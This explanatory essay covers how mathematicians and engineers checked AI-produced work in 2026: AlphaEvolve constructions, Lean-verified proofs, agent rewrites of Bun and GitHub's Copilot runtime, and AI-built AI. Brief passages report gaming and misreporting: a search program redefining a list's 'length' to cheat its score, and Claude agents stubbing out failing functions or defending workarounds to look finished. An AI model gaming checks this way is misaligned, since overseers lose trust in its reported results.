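In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Some of the programs were more than 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly judged progress from the scores, the solutions and pictures of the solutions. They sometimes let a search run longer to see whether it would find a simpler solution.

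They also had to watch for cheating. One program created its own type of list and redefined its "length". As with the GPU kernels, checking the solution with separate software can catch this.

A solution found by automated search can be worth studying even if it isn't the best one. AlphaEvolve's first construction for a geometric problem about Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. Georgiev and colleagues replaced them with simpler ones, added ideas from probability, and got a better result than AlphaEvolve's construction or the previous record.

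AlphaEvolve's best-known solution is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying that method twice handles 4 by 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as the first improvement for general number systems since Strassen. (An earlier scheme used 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.)

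Saving one multiplication matters because larger matrices can be repeatedly divided into 4 by 4 grids of smaller matrices. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns can be divided this way six times, so the scheme needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Nobody has to understand the scheme to verify it. Each of the 48 products is a combination of entries from one matrix times a combination of entries from the other. Software can prove that the scheme works for all matrices by expanding the products, adding them up, and checking all 4,096 coefficients against the correct answer.

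The original scheme used complex numbers, which makes it slower and less convenient for ordinary matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, looked for the scheme's symmetries, which are changes of coordinates that rearrange the 48 products but leave the scheme as a whole the same. They found a group of 32 symmetries that divides the products into two families, one of 16 and one of 32. Applying the symmetries to one product from each family generates the rest, so two products and a few symmetries are enough to describe the entire scheme.

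This shorter description helped Dumas and colleagues find a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers, because they had to check it on only the two starting products and four symmetries. The resulting scheme uses only fractions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the number of other operations, such as additions, to 204. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) starts from AlphaEvolve's schemes to search for methods for matrices of other sizes.

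Dumas and colleagues say that the origin of such symmetries is unclear, both in this scheme and in several that people found. The symmetries make the scheme much easier to describe, but they don't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or show whether fewer would work.

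## Mathematical proofs found by AI

Software could verify AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying matrices by checking 4,096 coefficients. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so they need a proof. In 2026, AI systems proved hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Many of these proofs come in two versions, one that a computer can check to confirm that the theorem is true and one written for people. The version for people is sometimes so badly written that experts have needed weeks to work out why the theorem is true.

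### How a proof checker works

Most of the computer-checked proofs in this section use a system called Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving programs correct, according to Fortnow (2026), in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

`theorem small_sum : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof `rfl` means the two sides are equal by calculation. A small program called the *kernel* does the calculation and accepts the proof. If the 4 were a 5, the kernel would reject the proof.

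The kernel checks every step of a longer proof in the same way. Each step must follow from an axiom, a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic, whether a person, a search program or a language model came up with it.

A reader can be sure that a machine-checked theorem is true without following its proof, if they trust the kernel, check that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and confirm that the statement and its definitions match what people meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how this worked for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. One file lists the twelve main statements and the axioms each one uses, so a person can check those instead of reading 249 pages. Anyone can also recheck the proofs with an independent kernel.

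A proof checker's kernel could have a bug. One reader of Fortnow's post had heard from better-informed people that Lean's bugs show up only in examples built to exploit them. Another thought an unsupervised group of AI agents might find one. That worry is reasonable after what happened with GPU kernels, and checking proofs with a second kernel is a good precaution because the second is unlikely to have the same bug.

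### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Mistakes in the statement are more likely than bugs in the kernel. The following example is meant to express the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13:

```
def gapSquared (p q : ℕ) : ℕ := (p - q)^2

theorem close_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ,
  n < p ∧ p < q ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ gapSquared p q ≤ 4
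```

In words, for every number n there are two primes p and q, both larger than n, whose squared difference is at most 4. The order of p and q in the definition does not seem to matter, because squaring removes a minus sign.

But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and in Lean a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. Since p is smaller than q, p − q is always 0, so 11 and 1,009 pass the test just as 11 and 13 do. The theorem therefore means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. The kernel would accept Euclid's proof, and someone who read only the theorem's name would think that a famous problem had been solved.

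Zvi made the same point about the ten results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He wrote that having Lean proofs doesn't show that they prove what OpenAI claimed, though the signs so far were good. Another reader of Fortnow's post said that a mistake in Python may cause a tolerable bug, while one wrong definition in Lean can make everything built on it worthless.

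The risk of misstating a theorem depends on how many definitions its statement needs. Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a person can check its statement in a minute. A theorem about fluids needs definitions of smooth functions, forces and what counts as a solution, any of which could be slightly wrong.

### Formal proofs are not for reading

Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days by translating a proof known since the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the Lean proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 15 months.

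The *de Bruijn factor* is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. One of Fortnow's readers reported factors of around 1,000 for three computer-checked proofs in complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve problems. Each line is precise, but people can understand formal proofs of this size only to the extent that someone has also written a shorter account.

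In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Formalizing a proof used to take teams of volunteers, but *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recounts how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered ChatGPT to a complete formal version of the argument by June 26, even though it relies on a theory from the early 20th century that still has no short proofs.

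### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest case of people coming to understand an AI proof is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that for some fixed fraction ε, no algorithm can solve 3SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

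OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released its own the same day. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, both give algorithms whose running time is 2 raised to at most a constant times this amount:

n × log log n / √(log n)

As n grows, the part after n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

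People can explain where the square root in the exponent comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns a 3-SAT problem into a network of K nodes in which every pair shares a string of bits, then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reports that each level of merging squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K).

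In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler proof, which they call "an elementary refutation of ETH". *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites it.

Hundreds of published results had assumed the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues found that much of this work could be saved, although a headline in WIRED called decades of research "irrelevant". They showed that many of the results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99). For example, the stronger hypothesis ruled out solving a certain route-finding problem on flat networks in much less than 2^(√n) steps, and the weaker one still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

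For this repair, Brunner and colleagues needed the new algorithms' running time but not the ideas behind them. Majdoddin asked a question that did depend on those ideas, namely how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best existing ones. For puzzles with as many conditions as variables, the original version needs about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin got this down to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3SAT in general, Majdoddin proved that no algorithm of a broad class that includes this one can win below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. So improving the constants won't make the method practical, and someone who wants a usable algorithm should look for a different kind of step. (Majdoddin worked with Claude models, which helped develop the proofs and draft the text.)

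The exact wording of the hypothesis also affects what counts as a refutation. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that a person can refute the original form by giving a different algorithm for each fraction ε. Refuting a stricter version requires a single algorithm that eventually beats every fraction. The 2026 algorithms refute both versions, but a proof that supplied a separate algorithm for each fraction would refute only the original. In a formal statement, the two versions differ in little more than the order of "for every" and "there exists".

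### How quickly people understood the proofs

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around at some fixed number, as hours do on a clock. It says that even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do it. OpenAI released a proof on October 6, along with 371 other results. Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026) gives an average of about three hours of computing per solved problem, with roughly 4,000 problems attempted. As of October 7, people understood almost none of the proofs.

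Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited irrelevant work, left gaps and scattered its claims, so Moshkovitz had GPT-6 Astra assemble the claims into usable statements. Moshkovitz then spent nearly all of the next few weeks working on the proof with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and several other experts. By October 30 Moshkovitz had given two talks on it. The main new idea turned out to be an unfamiliar way of encoding information, which Moshkovitz describes as "Hadamard with a noise test".

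Some of the confusion, then, came from the writing. Moshkovitz could state the central idea in a phrase and teach the construction in two hours to people who knew the field.

Anthropic handled its results on two other problems differently. One, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. Researchers had long believed that these take about n² and n³ steps. An internal Anthropic model found the key idea for solving both in fewer steps, and the company offered to pay Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams to write it up before anyone announced it. They simplified and strengthened the proof, and published exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves about 1% of the steps if everything else is equal.

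The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was proved on November 6. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial's value varies a fair amount, at least one input must have a noticeable effect on it. The minimum size of that effect depends on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of inputs. It follows that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on most random inputs for yes-or-no questions. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) came with a complete formalization in Lean. Scott Aaronson accepted the proof within two days of its release, though he recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that an earlier attempt failed in 2019. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), experts were still studying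 the argument at that point, and four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were preparing a shorter version.

| Result | Proof released | First human account |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | May 20 | Remarks by nine mathematicians, in May |
| Cycle double cover (a problem about networks) | July 9 | Exposition by one mathematician, in July |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | October 5 | Part of the release |
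| Unique Games | October 6 | Two talks, by October 30 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 26 | Elementary proof by two researchers, in November |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | November 6 | Shorter version in preparation by November 8 |

The first two accounts appear in Williamson's references. These problems are famous and experts are eager to read the answers, so the table probably overstates how quickly people usually come to understand such results. Fewer people are waiting for most of the other results from October 6.

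The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI proved that a smooth outside force can drive a solution to infinite speed in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the work began on September 1, a week before the announcement. The written proof is about 100 pages long, and OpenAI also formalized the result in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on the same approach, released a related proof for fluids without friction on the day of the announcement. Lean had verified it on August 22, a week after they obtained it. They then spent more than two weeks on the text and were still unhappy with it.

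Fortnow observes that Lean has become a kind of time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before explaining it properly. Buckmaster held back a further result because Lean hadn't finished checking it.

AI also proves theorems faster than people can absorb them. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. This means that the permanent of a matrix is far harder to compute than the determinant, though the two look much alike. The two proofs establish different bounds (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Aaronson and colleagues were still trying to take them in at dinner the next day when another result arrived. OpenAI had proved that the best possible method for multiplying large n by n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps, compared with about n^2.81 for Strassen's, according to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY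 SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026). This doesn't settle whether 48 multiplications are the fewest possible for 4 by 4 matrices, since it concerns how the number of steps grows with matrix size.

### Is anything lost?

Williamson thinks mathematicians have treated proof as a proxy for understanding, because understanding is hard to assess. The proxy worked well for centuries, since people rarely had one without the other. Now that AI systems search for proofs directly, Williamson expects the proxy to fail, as other proxies do when they become targets.

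Older cases include the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which a computer completed by checking many configurations. William Thurston thought the controversy over this proof had little to do with doubt about the theorem, and "reflected a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". A later proof about the equation a² + b² = c² takes up 200 terabytes.

Some mathematicians object to the new releases altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October 6 release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds that position untenable, because anyone may try to solve an open problem, and mathematicians' enjoyment of the search is no reason for the public to go without the answer. But Aaronson also wants people to understand the proofs, and expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could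 use them to do new things, including some practical ones.

The readers of Fortnow's post argued over the same question. One complained that OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes without advancing the science. Someone asked whether that was also true of Grigori Perelman, who was the first to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and someone replied that Perelman had introduced techniques that others went on to use. By that standard, it is too early to judge most of the AI proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. Experts did call the method of the unit distance proof "clever" and "elegant", though, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

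People who have worked on a problem tend to have mixed reactions to an AI proof that solves it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that a proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, and was pleased that it started where Yuen's 2016 paper had stopped, but needed time to digest it. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI proof that solved a problem its author had posed. Knowing the answer helped, but the proof was unsatisfying. The AI seemed to have worked through complications that would have made most people give up and look for a simpler route.

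That suggests a simpler proof may often exist, as it did for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but someone has to want to look for it. How OpenAI and Anthropic release their results affects who does. Aaronson points out that OpenAI's approach starts a race to explain messy proofs, which may bring little credit, while Anthropic's lets a company choose which mathematicians present the result. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, called the October release the beginning of the process of human understanding. It added that the future of research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs", and that mathematicians need the tools and computing power to pursue their own questions.

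## Large programs written by AI agents

Nobody can state in a few lines what a large program such as a web browser must do, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. In 2026, engineers had AI agents rewrite two large programs in a different programming language, using the old versions as the specification. Each new version has more than 750,000 lines, far more than one person could read carefully in the time the rewrite took.

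### Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and includes tools such as a package manager and a test runner. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in a language called Zig. The code later grew to 535,496 lines, not counting comments.

Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory. If they release it too early, the program may read or overwrite data that another part of the program has since stored there. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it.

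Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to move it to Rust by hand. Claude did it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on an employer's product.)

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. The resulting guide is 600 lines long, according to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on these stages:

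1. Translate every file, without trying to run anything.
2. Fix about 16,000 compiler errors.
3. Get each of Bun's commands to start.
4. Fix the code until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

One copy of Claude wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that the compiler had accepted but that released memory while another component was still using it.

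The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, or wrote long comments defending a workaround. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours. Sumner generally corrected the instructions in this way instead of repairing the code by hand.

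### GitHub's Copilot runtime

Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant. Its runtime manages sessions, tools and calls to language models, and several of Microsoft's code editors depend on it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the runtime's move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub reports spending around $120,000 on AI models and three weeks on the project, and estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub says that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

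Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old parts to the new ones. GitHub's engineers accepted that extra work and replaced one component at a time. They released 135 versions along the way, so users were running some of the new components while others were still in TypeScript. If a release broke something, the engineers could first check the components they had just replaced.

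InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the migration took 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that people can review before accepting. They averaged at least 6,250 lines of Rust each. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

### An old program as a specification

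When a program is being rewritten, the old version serves as an unusually detailed specification. If the documentation doesn't cover some case, an engineer or an agent can run the old program and see what happens. This is why Engineer's Codex considers rewrites especially suitable for agents. New software is harder, because people often discover what they want from it by trying it.

The engineers still needed tests to compare the two versions. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which both versions can run, so Sumner could use the same tests for both. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, and reports that the rewrite skipped or deleted none of them. This was sensible to check, because some AI-written GPU kernels had passed faulty tests.

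Tests miss behaviour that nobody thought to write down. For example, Bun's Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust function that replaced it treated the byte as an error and crashed the program. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

An old program also has bugs that people don't want to keep. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. The Rust version therefore had to do what the old program did except where it was wrong, and nobody had a complete list of those places.

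### How long it would take to read the code

If a careful reviewer covers 300 lines an hour, reading the roughly 780,000 lines of Rust that Bun had in July 2026 would take about 2,600 hours. To check the translation, the reviewer would also have to read the Zig code alongside it.

| What one person reads | Lines | Hours | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Zig | 535,496 | 1,785 | 45 |
| Bun in Rust | 780,000 | 2,600 | 65 |
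| Both versions of Bun | 1,315,496 | 4,385 | 110 |
| Copilot runtime in Rust | 800,000 | 2,667 | 67 |

The real reading speed could be half or twice this estimate without changing the conclusion. At the estimated speed, Sumner could have read about 26,000 lines in 11 eight-hour days, or 3% of a program this size. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines in a minute, and a person would need more than four hours to read them. Toub would have had to read almost two lines a second for three 40-hour weeks to get through all the code.

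Ten reviewers could review Bun's Rust code in six and a half weeks, but each would know only a tenth of it. Dividing the code this way could still help them find faults within a single file, though it is less useful for faults that depend on how distant parts of the program interact.

Sumner compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig, but did not say how many lines. Sumner also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions and enforcing the guide. Checking a sample of the code will probably reveal mistakes that the agents make often, but it can easily miss a mistake that occurs once.

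### Faults in code that looked right

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does something different. Here is one of them, simplified:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The Zig and Rust lines both appear to add a file to a list of files that need reloading, then check the result. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs the code inside the brackets. In Rust, the compiler removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, so that version never added the file to the list. Automatic reloading broke in some projects, but it worked in the developers' own version, which kept the check.

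A reviewer comparing these lines side by side might well have approved the Rust, because each word has an obvious counterpart. To notice the fault, they would have to know how Rust treats `debug_assert!` and see that the code inside the brackets does more than check a condition.

Reading the code would have helped more with another fault. Bun stores long filenames in blocks of memory, and the Zig code made each block large enough for 2,048 names. The Rust code used 64, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder. This lowered the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed a counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. The Rust version stopped with an error message at that point, whereas the Zig version on Mac and Linux would have written past the end of its list.

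Prisma, a company that hosts other people's applications on Bun, also reported improvements. In a test that repeatedly read the same stored file into memory, the Zig version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 readings, while a test release of the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 megabytes over 4,096 readings. Prisma's engineers tested the Rust version on the failures that mattered to their customers and found that it did better than the Zig version, but they did not try to settle whether people can trust automatically translated programs in general.

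The number of later fixes is harder to interpret. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) counts 36 security problems fixed in the week of the merge. Bun's first stable release in Rust came out on August 20 (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026), and an update two weeks later fixed 202 issues. Some of these faults may have been in the Zig code for years, so the totals don't show how accurate the translation was.

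### What the Rust compiler can prove

The Rust compiler accepts ordinary Rust code only if it can prove that the code never uses memory after releasing it, whatever the input. This is a limited form of formal verification. It applies whether a person or an AI wrote the program, and nobody has to read the program first.

The guarantee has an exception for code that programmers mark as `unsafe`. This code can use operations that the compiler cannot check, and the programmer is responsible for them. Bun needs some unsafe code because it relies on large components written in C and C++. In July, about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines were inside unsafe blocks, and 78% of those blocks were a single line long.

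These lines are a sensible place to start a review. At 300 lines an hour, one person could read them in just over two weeks. But a mistake in an unsafe block can affect code far from it. Random Chaos describes a bug report from the unfinished rewrite about a type called `PathString`. A program could create a `PathString`, free the memory holding its text, and then retrieve the text. It would get a reference to the freed memory, even though the code that retrieved the text contained nothing marked unsafe.

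Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report from a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe sites. It treats a site as fixed only if no safe code can cause undefined behaviour through it in a release version. This is a good standard because hiding an unsafe line inside a function with a safe-looking name would not remove the danger.

Even a complete guarantee of memory safety wouldn't show that Bun behaves correctly. The faulty `debug_assert!` line broke no memory rule, so the compiler accepted it. Engineers would need a proof about the program's behaviour to rule out faults like this.

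Proving that the old and new versions of Bun always behave alike, as STOKE does for short routines, would not be quite enough, because the new version would have to reproduce the old one's crashes and memory leaks. Engineers would first have to decide which behaviors they wanted to change.

Sumner's team uses more testing instead. A program called a fuzzer constantly generates unusual inputs for the parts of Bun that interpret files. By July it had run them 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes, which Claude proposed and people reviewed. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, because a crash is a bug under any specification, but it is much less useful for finding output that is plausible but wrong.

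### Who can maintain the new code

Sumner says anyone who understands the old Zig code also understands the Rust, and shows a function whose two versions match almost line for line. The claim is plausible because Claude translated the program without redesigning it. In *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, Liu (2026) points out that Bun's architecture and data structures date from the Zig version. The Rust version therefore inherited a functional decomposition that people had worked out over several years, and the people who know it still work on Bun.

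The close translation produced code that isn't in the usual Rust style. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that a traditional rewrite would have been in that style by the time it matched the old program's features, and that Bun instead paid to get deeper into technical debt, or work put off until later. Sumner also plans to move the code towards the usual style, but gradually and after the first release.

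Prisma's engineers, who had fixed bugs in the Zig version, found the Rust version easier to contribute to. They still want people to audit the unsafe code, review the translation, and rework its unusual parts in pieces "small enough for a human to reason about".

Other teams may find it hard to repeat Sumner's result. Gergely thinks they need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests. A rewrite is hardest to check at the companies with the most reason to want one, where the original programmers have left and the old program has few tests.

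### Experiments with AI-assisted code

Code can be hard to maintain because it is unclear or because nobody on the team has read it yet. Unclear code stays difficult after someone has read it, and may need rewriting. If the code is clear, the team only needs time to learn it, but they may have to do so while a service is down.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment on clarity with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers solved a programming task with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned those solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. The researchers had set out their plan in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), where they judge maintainability mainly by how easily a new developer can add features.

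The new developers took about as long with either kind of code and produced work of similar quality, with no statistically significant difference in time or quality. This is good evidence against the idea that code becomes hard to follow just because an AI helped write it. It doesn't rule out a small effect, and the tasks were far smaller than Bun.

The experiment also left out one of the main differences between the two kinds of code in practice, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code they received, whoever had written it. In an ordinary team, the person who wrote a piece of code can often explain or repair it quickly. If agents wrote it and nobody read it closely, the team has no such person. Borg and colleagues recommend studying this risk, which they call cognitive debt, along with the risk that AI assistants produce too much code.

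Microsoft has tried Copilot's coding agent on the core software of its .NET platform, which has millions of lines of code. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests, and people merged 535 of them, according to a summary on daily.dev. It succeeded most often at removing and tidying code (84.7%) and least often at making code faster (54.5%). The team found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

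Tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added, but the team warns that AI-written tests can treat wrong behaviour as correct. An agent that misunderstands a task may write a faulty program and a test that the program passes. Bun's tests were better evidence in this respect because they existed before Claude started the translation.

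## AI systems built largely by AI

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. Engineers who doubted a line of Bun's Rust code could look up the Zig line it came from, but no older program specifies what a large language model should do in each case. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

How much people can understand of the result depends on which part of the system they look at:

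- The *training code* is ordinary software that feeds data to a neural network and adjusts its weights.
- The *recipe* is the set of choices behind a model, such as its architecture, its training data and the behaviour that training rewards. Some of it is in the code, and the rest is in documents, experiment logs and people's memories.
- The *weights* are what training produces.
- The *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, is what many models write while they work on a problem, before they answer.

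Nobody has ever written a large model's weights by hand. When a company reports that AI is helping to build AI, it means models write training code and make some of the decisions about training.

### Who writes the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a fair measure of how much code there is to read.

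Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Many employees think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', but that doesn't help someone who hasn't read it. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

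AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. Both figures can be true because an engineer can plan a change and correct the agent without writing any of the final code. Google also found that AI had automated some parts of AI research without significantly speeding up the whole process.

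In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of recent models and the pace of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, although a company can release models more often without its research getting faster overall. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

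Experts can sometimes follow AI-written code quite easily. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how an AI method called TTT-Discover rewrote a GPU kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The new kernel beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task recognised its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

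### Who chooses the recipe

Agents do best when people have already defined a score. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

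Anthropic also had agents research whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

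Agents can also choose the parts of a recipe that affect how a model treats people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked faults that existing tests can measure. They note that research without such a test is riskier to automate, because people have to judge it themselves and may miss an agent's errors.

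Agents are weaker when nobody has set the goal for them. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Knowing which results to trust also matters for understanding a new recipe, because if an agent's write-up overstated its results, a reader could follow every step and still be wrong about what the recipe could do.

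### Research that the original authors judged

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tables of data meets unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, plus money for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' versions as they would a conference submission, giving them a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

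The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. But their judgement was poor. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

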